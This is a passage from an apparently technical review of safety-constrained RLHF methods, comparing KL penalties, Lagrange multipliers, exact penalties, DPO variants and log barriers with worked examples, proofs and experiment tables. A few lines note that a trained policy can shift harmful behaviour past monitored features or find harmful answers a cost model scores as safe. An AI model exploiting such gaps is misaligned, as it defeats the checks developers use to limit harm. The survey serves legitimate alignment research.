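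A barrier on the same features would have the same problem. It could keep all twenty within their limits throughout training while the harmful behaviour moved elsewhere. Making the constraint steeper doesn't fix this, because the problem is what the constraint measures.

KL can also be selective if the developer chooses where to measure it. Instead of computing it on the customer's data, the program could compute it only on safety data, such as harmful requests that the reference refuses:

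minimise L_task + λ × (average KL(π‖π_ref) over the safety prompts).

The KL term would then penalise the model for abandoning its refusals, but not directly for the altered arithmetic. Protection would depend on the choice of prompts, because the penalty applies to a change only if it affects behaviour on them. This version also inherits any faults that the reference model has on those prompts.

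Kaczér and colleagues tested a defence close to this design. They mixed ordinary, harmless prompts, with answers generated by the original model, into the training data. Training a policy to predict the reference model's samples is equivalent, on average, to minimising the reversed divergence KL(π_ref‖π) on those prompts. Broad misalignment fell from 18.8% to 1.9% on average, and the model fully learned the narrow task. Incoherent answers stayed at 14.5%, compared with 1.3% when KL covered the customer's data. Measuring the divergence on selected prompts therefore kept most of the safety benefit but lost most of the coherence benefit.

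### What a replacement would have to keep and add

A barrier on harmful answers does not keep answers coherent, so a developer could also limit the rate of incoherent answers or keep a light KL penalty alongside the barrier.

The KL penalty also steadied training on out-of-date data and slowed the loss of variety in responses, neither of which has much to do with harm. A safety barrier has little effect while the policy is far from the limit, so it wouldn't help a run that became unstable there. Stability therefore needs separate handling, and step limits, clipping or reference resets might help. These can be used with any objective.

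Of the KL penalty's functions, protection from reward-model error looks the easiest to hand to another method. Pessimistic reward training and gradient regularisation both matched or beat the KL penalty on policies of up to 3 billion parameters. Neither experiment included a limit on harm, though, and when such a limit constrains the policy, training may push it toward high-reward outputs on which these methods have not been tested.

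Harmful changes have to be identified using a list of features, a set of prompts or a cost model, and each leaves something out. A cost model scores the finished answer, so the policy can't get around it by producing the same answer through a different part of the network, as it can with the internal features in BLOCK-EM. However, the policy can still find harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe.

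## Penalties and Lagrange multipliers for harmful behaviour

The usual way to use a cost model is to keep the KL anchor and also charge the policy for cost. Training then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) − λ E[c(x, y)],

where λ is the price of one unit of cost. With λ fixed, this is ordinary RLHF with r − λc as the reward, so the closed form and the usual training algorithms still apply. The difficulty is choosing λ, because developers generally have a threshold in mind and not a price.

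### The price that meets the threshold

In the running example, λ changes only the weight of the unsafe response, from 2.73 to 2.73 × e^(−2λ). The weights of the other two responses still add up to 4.78. The unsafe response has a probability of exactly 0.10 when its weight is one ninth of that sum:

2.73 × e^(−2λ) = 4.78/9 ≈ 0.531, so λ = ½ log(2.73/0.531) ≈ 0.82.

The resulting policy gives the safe and helpful response 83% of the time and refuses 7% of the time, whereas raising β to meet the same threshold produced refusals 22% of the time. Penalising harmful behaviour directly therefore sacrifices much less helpfulness than strengthening the KL penalty.

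The right value of λ depends on the rewards, though. If the unsafe response scored 3 instead of 2, λ would have to rise by exactly 1, to 1.82. If λ stayed at 0.82, the policy would give the unsafe response 45% of the time. In a real training run, the right value also depends on the prompts and the reference, so many methods adjust λ as training proceeds.

### Safe RLHF

For *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers first labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech and financial crime. They then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

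The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons in the standard way. The cost model also has to learn where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies, so its loss has three terms:

−log σ(c₁ − c₂) − log σ(s₁c₁) − log σ(s₂c₂),

where response 1 is the more harmful of the pair and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term puts the two responses in order. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

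Training then alternates between two steps. In the policy step, PPO improves a combination of reward and cost at the current λ, with a KL coefficient β of 0.1. The program puts half of the KL penalty in the reward and half in the cost, then divides the total by 1 + λ to keep the updates at a steady size. Before that division, the objective is

E[r] − λ E[c] − (β/2)(1 + λ) KL(π‖π_ref).

A higher multiplier therefore strengthens the anchor as well as the charge for harm. In the multiplier step, the program updates λ by

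log λ_{k+1} = log λ_k + αλ_k J,

where α is a learning rate and J is a moving average of the cost minus the threshold. The multiplier rises while the average cost is too high and falls while it is below the limit.

The researchers ran three rounds of this on Alpaca-7B, collecting new preferences and training new reward and cost models each time. The share of answers to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and the final model was also more helpful than the original. These gains can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because from the second round onwards the training prompts included successful attacks on earlier versions of the model. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) later tested other Llama-family models and found the same advantage over training on a single preference.

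The original experiments also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but GPT-4 still preferred the results of the adaptive multiplier. In theory, some fixed weight has the same optimum as the constraint, so the adaptive method's advantage may come from the wide gaps between the weights tested, the changing strength of the KL penalty or the path of training.

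### Why the policy swings across the limit

A multiplier reacts only after the policy has broken the limit. The simplest update is

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + α(E[c] − b)).

The multiplier λ keeps rising as long as the cost exceeds the threshold, so it peaks just as the cost gets back down to the threshold. By then λ is too large, and the policy overshoots to the safe side. λ then falls while the cost is below the threshold, until it is too small and the cost rises above the threshold again.

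The table shows the effect of adding this update, with α = 2 and λ starting at zero, to the earlier run that had both a step limit and an anchor.

| Step | Multiplier λ | Unsafe probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.118 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.190 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.159 |
| 11 | 1.07 | 0.109 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.080 |
| 25 | 0.76 | 0.101 |
| 29 | 0.80 | 0.106 |

The policy breaks the limit at every step from 2 to 11. The multiplier passes its correct value of 0.82 between steps 7 and 8, but the policy takes several more steps to respond. The swings then shrink because the KL anchor pulls the policy towards the solution for the current multiplier. With only the step limit, the policy and the multiplier keep circling the solution, so removing the anchor would also remove the damping.

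The update in Safe RLHF adds two more delays. The moving average lags behind changes in cost, and λ changes by roughly αλ²J at each step. A multiplier that has fallen to 0.1 during a long safe period therefore grows about a hundred times more slowly after a new violation than one at 1.

The simple update does bound the average excess cost over training. Each step raises λ by at least α times the excess cost, so after K steps from λ = 0 the average excess is at most λ_K/(αK). If λ stays bounded, this bound goes to zero as training continues. But safe policies can offset unsafe ones in that average, and the developer deploys only one policy, usually the last. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) points out that averaging the parameters of a large model over training is not an option.

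Primal-dual methods alternate between updating the policy and updating the multiplier. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that the iterates of these methods may not converge, even when the problem is convex in the policy's probabilities. However, *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) proves global convergence at polynomial rates for two primal-dual algorithms that learn directly from human comparisons. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions and a policy class that can represent every policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) observes that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to satisfy the constraint.

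### Fixed penalties

A developer can avoid the swings in λ by fixing the price. Charging for all cost, as in the objective at the start of this section, works only if the price is almost exactly right. If it is too low, the policy breaks the limit, and if it is too high, the policy gives up reward to become safer than the developer asked. The alternative is to charge only for the violation,

v(π) = max(0, E[c] − b).

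In the running example, this makes the result much less sensitive to the price:

| Penalty | Unsafe probability when the unsafe reward is 2 | Unsafe probability when the unsafe reward is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 × cost | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 2 × cost | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 2 × violation | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The last row is an instance of the exact-penalty theorem. Let F(π) be the usual objective, expected reward minus β times KL, and let π* be the best policy that satisfies the constraint. If duality holds with multiplier λ*, then maximising F(π) − λv(π) gives exactly π* for any fixed λ > λ*.

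The proof takes one chain of inequalities. Duality means that F(π) − λ*(E_π[c] − b) ≤ F(π*) for every policy π. The violation v(π) is never negative and never smaller than E_π[c] − b, so

F(π) − λv(π) ≤ F(π) − λ*v(π) ≤ F(π) − λ*(E_π[c] − b) ≤ F(π*).

The policy π* reaches this upper bound because its violation is zero. The first inequality is strict for any policy that violates the constraint, so such a policy scores lower. Among the policies that satisfy the constraint, only π* reaches F(π*), because F is strictly concave.

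The developer needs only an upper bound on λ*. Liu and colleagues use a standard bound that also holds with the KL term included. If some policy has margin ξ > 0 and objective value F₀, then λ* is at most (F(π*) − F₀)/ξ. In the running example, removing the unsafe response from the KL-penalised solution gives a policy with a margin of 0.10. The resulting bound is 1.35, safely above 0.82.

The theorem depends on the corner in max(0, ·), where the slope of the penalty jumps from zero to λ. Squaring the violation removes the corner, but the slope is then almost zero for tiny violations, so some violation remains at any finite weight. Raising the weight shrinks the remaining violation but also increases the curvature.

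Duality also requires a concave objective and a convex cost over a convex set of policies. These conditions hold for response probabilities but not for a network's weights. A network may be able to represent two policies but not their mixture, and averaging their weights generally doesn't produce that mixture. There may therefore be no finite λ* that satisfies the duality inequality for the policies the network can represent. Even if the network could represent every policy, the theorem would apply only to the global maximum, and training might stop at a local maximum that exceeds the cost limit.

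### Certifiable Safe RLHF

Pandit and colleagues apply this penalty to language models. Their method, CS-RLHF, keeps the KL term and replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed weight λ on violations, set to 20 for the main training run. If the average cost of a batch of responses exceeds the threshold, the update includes λ times the cost gradient, and otherwise it leaves out the cost term.

They say that the penalty guarantees feasibility, but their theorem shows only that the optimal policy exceeds the threshold by at most ε if rewards lie between −R_max and R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε. Allowing this small violation avoids the convexity assumption, but the theorem still assumes that training finds the global optimum. The proof also needs the safe optimum to have a non-negative reward. Without that, the same argument requires λ to be at least 2R_max/ε, and including the KL term, which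 the theorem leaves out, would raise the requirement further.

In the running example, rewards go up to 2, so keeping the violation below 0.01 would require λ = 200 under this theorem. Under the exact-penalty theorem, λ > 0.82 is enough, or λ > 1 without the KL term. The bound is too loose to be useful in the actual experiments. The training settings include a clipping range of 50 for scores, and if that is the bound on reward, λ = 20 limits the violation only to 2.5, even though the cost is a probability and never exceeds 1. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a moderate λ by experiment and did not use R_max.

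They also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels. They argue that Safe RLHF's cost model learns too much from comparisons, because K responses to a prompt give K(K − 1)/2 pairs but only K safety labels. If both responses in a pair are safe, the comparison still raises the cost of the slightly worse one, and enough comparisons can push it above zero. On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF data, the older model recognised all 534 unsafe answers but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. The classifier, trained on the same data, flagged 22 safe answers and missed 8 unsafe ones. The older model's overall accuracy was therefore 58%, which is hard to reconcile with the figures of about 86% or higher that *Safe RLHF* reported for most of its cost models on its own test data.

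To separate the effects of the two changes, Pandit and colleagues trained a policy with each combination of them. They tested each policy on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a collection of requests for harmful content, and human evaluators judged the answers.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe answers | Safe and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
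| Safe RLHF | Fixed price on violations | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed price on violations | 91.5% | 85.5% |

Both changes helped, and when each was used alone, the new cost model helped slightly more than the new objective. WildGuard, an outside safety classifier, ranked the four policies in the same order. These results favour the method, but 17 of the 200 answers were still unsafe.

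In theory, once the fixed penalty coefficient is above λ*, raising it further should not change the optimal policy. In another of their experiments, however, setting λ = 30 made the policy so cautious that many safe answers lost much of their reward. Either training did not reach the theorem's optimum or the cost estimates were too noisy. Noise alone can have this effect, because a batch can exceed the limit by chance and trigger the full penalty even when the policy's true average cost is within the limit.

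### Finding the multiplier before training

Huang and colleagues calculate λ* before they train the policy at all. Their method uses the closed form for the KL-penalised policy. For a given λ, the best achievable value of the Lagrangian, which is F(π) + λ times the margin, is

D(λ) = β log Σ π_ref(y|x) exp([r(x, y) − λ(c(x, y) − b)]/β),

averaged over prompts. This dual function is convex, and its slope at λ is the margin of the corresponding policy. At λ = 0 in the running example, the slope is −0.26, the margin of the policy without a cost term. The minimum lies where the slope, and so the margin, is zero, at λ = 0.82.

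The program samples responses from the reference once, scores them for reward and cost, and minimises D over one multiplier per constraint. The developer then trains a single policy on r − λ*c, either by reinforcement learning or with a version of DPO. Because λ* is fixed before training, the developer doesn't have to adjust it as the policy changes. The developer can also try new thresholds before the final training run by repeating only the minimisation, which takes little compute.

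However, the calculation depends on the samples. Huang and colleagues illustrated it with 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. If the reference model gives a particular harmful answer one time in a thousand, 128 samples will miss it about 88% of the time, even though training may later make that answer common. The multiplier is also correct only for the ideal policy, and a trained network may end up above or below the limit.

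This method relies on the anchor even more than Safe RLHF does, because the smooth formula for D comes from the KL term. As β goes to zero, D comes to depend only on the highest-scoring response to each prompt, which a sample from the reference may not contain.

### Safety labels in preference pairs

Preference-based methods can avoid separate reward and cost models. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* was an early attempt to add a safety constraint to DPO, and reported higher rewards than Safe RLHF under the same constraint. But it still needed reward and cost models to relabel each pair according to r − λc.

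*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) needs only the pairs and a safe or unsafe label for each response. If people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, SafeDPO swaps the two so that the safe one is preferred. It then trains with the DPO loss plus an extra safety margin for pairs with different labels. Kim and colleagues tested it on models of up to 13 billion parameters and found a large improvement in safety with competitive helpfulness. In their presentation, they describe its safety as nearly perfect but its answers as more conservative.

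Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, derive the extra margin from a single objective. Let s(y) be 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and let C be the charge for an unsafe response. They maximise

E[r − Cs] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

which is the fixed-price objective with C in place of λ and a binary cost. As in DPO, the normalising sum cancels in the ratio of two responses, and the Bradley–Terry model replaces the difference in reward with human preference odds. For a winner y_w and a loser y_l, this gives

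π*(y_w)/π*(y_l) = [π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] × [P(y_w preferred)/P(y_l preferred)]^(1/β) × exp(−C(s_w − s_l)/β).

Everything on the right comes from the reference, the human preferences or the safety labels. Training can therefore fit the policy's ratio to this target without a reward model. To do so, rearrange the identity so that the human odds stand alone. The odds of people preferring the loser should equal

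R = exp(−[u + C(s_w − s_l)]), where u = β log[π(y_w)π_ref(y_l) / (π(y_l)π_ref(y_w))].

Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO) measures the mismatch between R and the human odds with a Bregman divergence. For a convex function φ, the Bregman divergence between two numbers a and b is φ(a) − φ(b) − φ′(b)(a − b), the gap between φ at a and its tangent line drawn at b. If φ is strictly convex, the gap is zero only when a = b. Every such φ therefore has the same ideal solution, but each weights the training pairs differently. One choice, the logistic function, reduces the loss to

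log(1 + R) = −log σ(u + C(s_w − s_l)).

This is the SafeDPO loss, with C as its safety margin. If both responses have the same label, the extra term is zero and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

A larger C makes the ideal policy safer in theory, but it makes the loss unusable in training because R contains the factor exp(−C(s_w − s_l)). Suppose C is 30 and the policy still equals the reference, so u = 0. A pair with an unsafe winner and a safe loser has R = e^(−30), and the logistic loss gives it almost no weight. The update on that pair is also in the wrong direction, because it always raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. A pair with a safe winner and an unsafe loser has R = e^30, which produces an enormous gradient for some choices of φ.

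Nguyen and colleagues instead edit the preference data to get the effect of a very large penalty C. If the winner is unsafe and the loser is safe, they swap the two, because a large enough penalty would reverse that preference. If both responses are unsafe, they drop the pair, because the ideal policy would almost never give either one. A smaller C in the loss then adds a further margin for the remaining pairs with one safe and one unsafe response.

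This may not fully solve the numerical problem. With the φ and C = 30 used in their main runs, the formula gives a pair with a safe winner and an unsafe loser an initial weight of about 10¹⁵, compared with 0.5 for a pair with equal labels. They cap the size of each gradient, which probably keeps such pairs from wrecking training. Swapping also changes the data, so the proof that the original loss recovers the ideal policy does not directly cover the altered version.

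The experiments trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B on about 27,000 pairs and compared BSO with supervised fine-tuning, Safe RLHF, SafeDPO and SACPO, which trains for helpfulness first and safety second. BSO gave the best combination of helpfulness and safety on both models, with a larger lead on the smaller one. BSO also ranked first on both measures in a separate evaluation of the Llama model, with DeepSeek-V4 as judge. Training took about 20 minutes for the smaller model and 45 minutes for the larger one on a single H200 GPU, far less than a full reinforcement learning run.

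The best penalty for the smaller model was C = 30. Lower values left too many unsafe answers, while values of 40 and above reduced helpfulness without making the model safer. The main evaluation used reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project, so its safety scores may share the weaknesses that Pandit and colleagues found in that project's cost model.

Neither SafeDPO nor BSO lets the developer set a maximum rate of harmful answers. In the running example, C = 0.82 would give the unsafe response a probability of exactly 0.10, but finding that value requires the same calculation as before. With very large values of C, or with swapped pairs, the target is close to zero harmful answers, even if the developer would have accepted a higher rate.

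BSO also keeps the KL anchor, despite the Bregman divergence in its name. That divergence measures how far the policy's ratios are from those implied by the data, not how far the policy has moved from the reference. The target still comes from the KL-penalised objective, and its formula includes the reference probabilities and β. Changing φ changes how training approaches the target, but not the target itself.

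## Log barriers in the training objective

Unlike an adaptive multiplier, a log barrier increases the penalty on cost before the policy reaches the limit. The idea comes from numerical optimisation, where the economist Ragnar Frisch proposed logarithmic barriers in the 1950s and Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick developed them into a general method in the 1960s. Interest revived after 1984, when Narendra Karmarkar published a fast algorithm for linear programming that proved closely related to barrier methods. These methods are called "interior-point" methods because they approach the solution from inside the feasible set.

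### The implied multiplier and the central path

With one constraint, the barrier method maximises

F(π) + η log h(π),

where F is the usual KL-penalised objective, h is the margin and η > 0 is the barrier weight. The log barrier falls to minus infinity as the margin goes to zero, so the best policy always keeps some margin. Outside the feasible set the logarithm is undefined, so training has to start from a policy that already satisfies the constraint.

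The derivative of log h is 1/h times the derivative of h, and h falls by one unit for each unit of expected cost. The gradient of the whole objective is therefore

∇F − (η/h) ∇E[c].

This is the gradient of the fixed-multiplier objective from the previous section, with λ = η/h. At η = 0.01, the multiplier on the cost is 0.1 when the margin h is 0.1, and 10 when the margin is 0.001. The training program computes this multiplier from the current margin, so it has no second variable to adjust and avoids the delay that made the adaptive multiplier overshoot.

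Each value of η has its own best policy, and these policies form the central path. In the running example, with β = 0.5, the path looks like this:

| Barrier weight η | Unsafe probability | Margin h | Implied multiplier η/h | Objective value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.069 | 1.44 | 0.074 |
| 0.03 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 1.01 | 0.027 |
| 0.01 | 0.089 | 0.011 | 0.88 | 0.0096 |
| 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.0012 | 0.82 | 0.0010 |

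As η shrinks, the unsafe probability rises towards the threshold of 0.10 without reaching it, and the implied multiplier approaches 0.82, the correct value found earlier.

The loss in the last column is always below η. With m constraints, the general bound is mη, provided that F and all the margins are concave, as they are over response probabilities. To prove it, let π_η be the exact optimum for a given η, and set λ_i = η/h_i(π_η) for each constraint. At π_η, the barrier objective and the Lagrangian F + Σλ_i h_i have the same gradient. The Lagrangian is concave, so π_η maximises it too. The best feasible policy π* has no negative margins, which gives

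F(π*) ≤ F(π*) + Σλ_i h_i(π*) ≤ F(π_η) + Σλ_i h_i(π_η) = F(π_η) + mη.

The last step holds because each product λ_i h_i(π_η) equals η. A developer with ten constraints who can accept a loss of 0.1 can therefore set η to 0.01 without knowing any of the correct multipliers.

Starting with a tiny η works badly because the barrier's curvature in the direction of the margin is η/h², which equals λ²/η on the central path and so grows without limit as η shrinks. Classical methods instead start with a large η, find the optimum, reduce η by a fixed factor and continue from there.

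The barrier also doesn't make training safe by itself, because a finite step can take the policy past the limit. There h is negative, so η/h is negative too, and the gradient formula rewards cost and pushes the policy further past the limit. A method that has to stay safe during training must also bound the step size.

The barrier does not replace the KL term, because it controls only how harmful responses are on average and does not keep them varied. If β is zero in the running example, replacing a safe response with an unsafe one gains one unit of reward, so the optimum is where η/h = 1. With η = 0.01, the policy gives the unsafe response 9% of the time, the safe one 91% of the time, and never refuses. Adding thousands of other possible responses would not add variety, because the objective depends only on average reward and average cost, and for a single prompt a mixture of at most two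 responses can always achieve the best combination of these. Without the KL term, the policy therefore collapses onto one or two responses.

### Barriers in reinforcement learning

Yongshuai Liu, Jiaxin Ding and Xin Liu brought the log barrier into deep reinforcement learning in 2020 with Interior-Point Policy Optimization, which adds one barrier per constraint to PPO's clipped objective. The method did well on simulated control tasks. But *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2025) states that nobody had yet proved that a log-barrier policy gradient method would both stay safe while learning and converge to a near-optimal policy.

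They give a proof for LB-SGD, an algorithm that Usmanova and colleagues designed for problems where only noisy measurements of the objective and constraints are available. The proof is set in a constrained Markov decision process, where an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and each action earns a reward and may add to one or more costs. The algorithm samples sequences of actions from the current policy, uses them to estimate every margin and gradient, and combines these estimates in the barrier formula above, with a step size that depends on the margins.

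With high probability, every policy produced during training satisfies the constraints. The final policy comes within about ε of the best possible reward, apart from an error that depends on what the policy class can represent. The number of samples grows as ε⁻⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving ε requires about 64 times as many. For the most efficient comparable method that Ni and Kamgarpour list, the number grows as ε⁻⁴, so halving ε requires only about 16 times as many, but that method guarantees the constraints only on average over training.

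### A barrier that continues past the limit

Language-model researchers first used a softer version, the relaxed log barrier. It follows the logarithm while the margin is at least some small value s, and then continues as a straight line with the same slope. The implied multiplier becomes

λ = η / max(h, s).

This barrier is defined everywhere, so training can start from an unsafe policy. With the common choice s = η², the multiplier never exceeds 1/η, and when the margin is below s, the barrier penalizes cost at a fixed rate. In the concave case, the best policy still satisfies the constraint if 1/η is greater than the correct multiplier λ*, which in the running example means any η below about 1.2. Intermediate policies during training may violate the constraint.

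In *L3Ms*, Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024) used the relaxed barrier to fine-tune LLaMA-7B on instructional conversations. They minimised the ordinary supervised loss on example answers while requiring minimum average scores for other properties. They reduced η during a single training run, taking one optimisation step at each value, and acknowledge that this is not guaranteed to converge for language models. In tests with limits on response length, the average fell inside every range they set. For example, it was 64 tokens when the required range was 50 to 75.

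They then set minimum scores for helpfulness and harmlessness and compared the barrier with a learned multiplier. Both methods met the minimums, but the multiplier overshot them and was extremely sensitive to its learning rate. The average loss on the example answers was between 0.804 and 0.820 with the barrier, and at least 0.822 with the multiplier. The difference is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.3 in the reported losses.

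This method has no KL penalty, which saves the memory needed for a reference model. Its supervised loss already keeps the model close to the example answers by penalising it for giving them low probability. An RLHF objective without a KL penalty has no such term, so the result doesn't show that a barrier can replace the KL penalty in RLHF.

In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) kept the KL penalty alongside the constraints. Their method, MOPO, maximises how often people would prefer the policy's responses on one criterion, such as helpfulness, and sets minimum preference rates for the others. They tried it with a relaxed barrier and with Lagrange multipliers on five models, from the small phi-1.5 to Llama-3.1-8B, using four pairs of criteria. On the main criterion, the multiplier version scored higher in 14 of the 20 comparisons and the barrier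 version in four, with two ties. No gap exceeded 0.05 on a normalised scale, while standard deviations reached 0.08. In a test with three criteria, the multiplier version was more clearly ahead on helpfulness, 0.39 to 0.30, with almost no difference on harmlessness.

The barrier therefore has no evident advantage in the quality of the final policy. The comparison provides little evidence about safety, because MOPO regularly resets its thresholds based on what an earlier policy achieved, whereas a limit on harm has to stay fixed.

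### ZO-LBPG

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) applies the strict barrier to RLHF. The method requires every policy that produces text during training to satisfy the constraints, including the temporary variants that the program creates to estimate gradients, since people have to read the variants' answers too.

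The method, Zeroth-Order Log-Barrier Policy Gradient (ZO-LBPG), maximises E[r] + η Σ log h_i, with no KL term. It uses no reward model or cost model. "Zeroth-order" means that it finds gradients by changing the parameters slightly and comparing the results, without differentiating through the network. Chen and colleagues write each constraint as a minimum harmlessness score. Defining cost as the highest possible score minus the harmlessness score turns the minimum score into a maximum cost and leaves the margin unchanged.

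Each update begins by estimating the margins. The current policy produces a batch of responses, and several evaluators say whether each response is acceptable. The method assumes an evaluator says yes to response y with probability σ(b − c(y)), so evaluators split evenly on a response at the threshold and agree more the further it is from the threshold. The program can therefore estimate b − c(y) from the share of yes answers. If 73% of evaluators accept a response, its cost is about log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1 unit below the threshold. The program averages these values over the batch to estimate h. A unanimous vote would give an infinite value, so the program replaces the two ends of the logarithmic curve with straight lines.

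Overestimating h would make the barrier too weak, so the program subtracts an allowance for error from the estimate and uses the resulting lower confidence bound, h_low, in place of h. The implied multiplier becomes η/h_low, which is larger than the true value, η/h, whenever the allowance is large enough.

The program estimates the gradients by perturbing the policy's d parameters by a small distance μ in a random direction v. The original and perturbed policies answer the same prompt using the same random numbers, so their answers are identical until the policies first choose different tokens. Evaluators compare the two answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the program converts the vote shares into estimated score differences. It multiplies each difference by (d/μ)v and averages over many pairs. Without the shared random numbers, nearly identical policies could give very different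 answers by chance, and the factor d/μ would magnify that noise.

Each pair also has its own random direction. Earlier zeroth-order methods for RLHF used one direction for all the pairs in an update. A shared direction gives the right gradient on average over many updates, but any single estimate can be far off. This is a problem because a safety guarantee has to hold for every update.

The last stage limits the length of the step, u. Let a be an upper bound on how fast the margin changes in the direction of the step, and S an upper bound on its curvature. Moving a distance u can then reduce the margin by at most au + Su²/2. The program requires

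u ≤ h_low / (√(S h_low) + 2a),

and substituting this limit shows that the loss is at most h_low/2. With h_low = 0.1, a = 0.5 and S = 1, for example, the longest allowed step is 0.076 and could use up at most 0.041 of the margin. With several constraints, the program takes the smallest of these limits. A second cap, based on the curvature of the barrier objective, ensures that the step improves that objective.

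### What the safety theorem assumes

The half-margin rule stops any single step from crossing the limit, but repeated halving could still bring the margin arbitrarily close to zero. The safety theorem gives a lower bound that holds throughout training. It covers problems with finitely many states and actions and bounded scores, under these conditions:

- Evaluators' choices follow known, strictly increasing functions of the true scores, and the inverses of these functions have bounded first and second derivatives over the range of possible scores.
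- The program can generate responses from two policies using the same random numbers.
- The developer knows a starting policy whose margins are all at least some ν > 0.
- The first and second derivatives of the policy's log-probabilities are bounded for all parameter values.
- At every parameter setting, a single direction exists that increases all the nearly exhausted margins at once, each at a rate of at least ℓ. A margin counts as nearly exhausted if it is positive but no greater than a fixed level ν′, where ν′ ≤ ν.
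- The barrier weight η is no greater than 1 or ν′.
- The batches are large enough to estimate the gradients with an error of order η and the margins with an error of order η².
- The perturbation μ is at most cη/(2L), where L bounds how fast any margin can change with the parameters.

If each update's estimates are accurate enough with probability at least 1 − δ, then with probability at least 1 − Tδ all T updates are safe in the following sense. Every policy that training produces has margins of at least cη, and every perturbed policy has margins of at least cη/2, where

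c = (3/2) × (ℓ/(18mL))^m.

The proof shows that once the smallest margin falls to a certain fraction of η, the barrier terms dominate the gradient and the product of the small margins stops falling. But one margin can still shrink while others grow, and this worst case becomes more severe with each added constraint. In the most favourable case, ℓ = L, the constant c is 1/12 for one constraint, 1/864 for two and about 1/105,000 for three.

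A lower floor requires more accurate measurement. The permitted error in the margins is proportional to c²η²/m, and the number of responses needed grows with the inverse square of that error. Adding a second constraint therefore multiplies the required number of responses by at least 100 million if η, ℓ and L stay the same. A developer who wanted separate limits for violence, fraud and privacy could not rely on this theorem in practice.

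The starting condition is easier to meet. In the running example, the reference has a margin of 0.05, and a supervised model that refuses often may be safe enough to start from. The condition about a common direction is harder to check because it must hold at every parameter setting.

A second theorem shows that the method also finds a good policy. It adds two assumptions, which Ni and Kamgarpour also use. The non-zero eigenvalues of the policy's Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the parameters affect the policy's choices, must stay above a positive constant. The policy class must also approximate the improvements that the optimal policy would make. Under these assumptions, a feasible policy at which the barrier objective has zero gradient falls short of the optimum by at most mη plus an approximation error. The mη term matches the earlier bound for concave problems,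 even though the objective here is not concave in the parameters.

### The two experiments

In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues used an artificial decision problem with six states, three actions, three constraints and 18 parameters. They compared ZO-LBPG with the zeroth-order primal-dual method of Liu, Kline and Wei, whose convergence proofs the previous section described. Both methods made 2,000 updates with simulated evaluators, over ten random seeds. The low-noise runs had 64 evaluators per question, while the high-noise runs had eight and used smaller batches.

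| Method | Noise | Policies that broke a constraint | Smallest margin | Reward below the constrained optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | Low | 0% | 0.081 | 0.58 |
| ZO-LBPG | High | 0% | 0.127 | 0.93 |
| Primal-dual | Low | 66.6% | −0.118 | 0.08 |
| Primal-dual | High | 68.9% | −0.179 | 0.18 |

The perturbed policies also stayed safe under ZO-LBPG, with a smallest margin of 0.048. But the starting policy was only 1.44 below the constrained optimum, and the method closed about 60% of that gap with low noise and 35% with high noise. The barrier's bias explains little of the remaining gap, since it is at most mη = 0.15 with η = 0.05 and three constraints. Most of the remaining gap seems to come from conservatively short steps, since doubling the number of response pairs in the low-noise runs reduced it from 0.58 to 0.48.

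Shared random numbers improved the primal-dual method's gradient estimates, but 64.1% of its policies still violated a constraint because its multiplier kept oscillating. Its average margin late in training was close to zero, as the method's theory predicts.

The second experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, with one constraint and η = 0.05. The reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project supplied the true scores, which the program used to simulate 256 evaluators per question. On the cost scale, which runs from 0 to 5, the threshold was 2.75 and the starting policy averaged about 1.86. Each full run had 300 updates. Chen and colleagues ran both constrained methods with three seeds and the unconstrained one with a single seed.

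| Method | Helpfulness, last 100 updates | Policies with a negative estimated margin | Smallest estimated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 2.74 | 0% | 0.025 |
| Primal-dual | 2.94 | 43.5% | −0.51 |
| No constraint | 3.52 | 91.7% | −1.03 |

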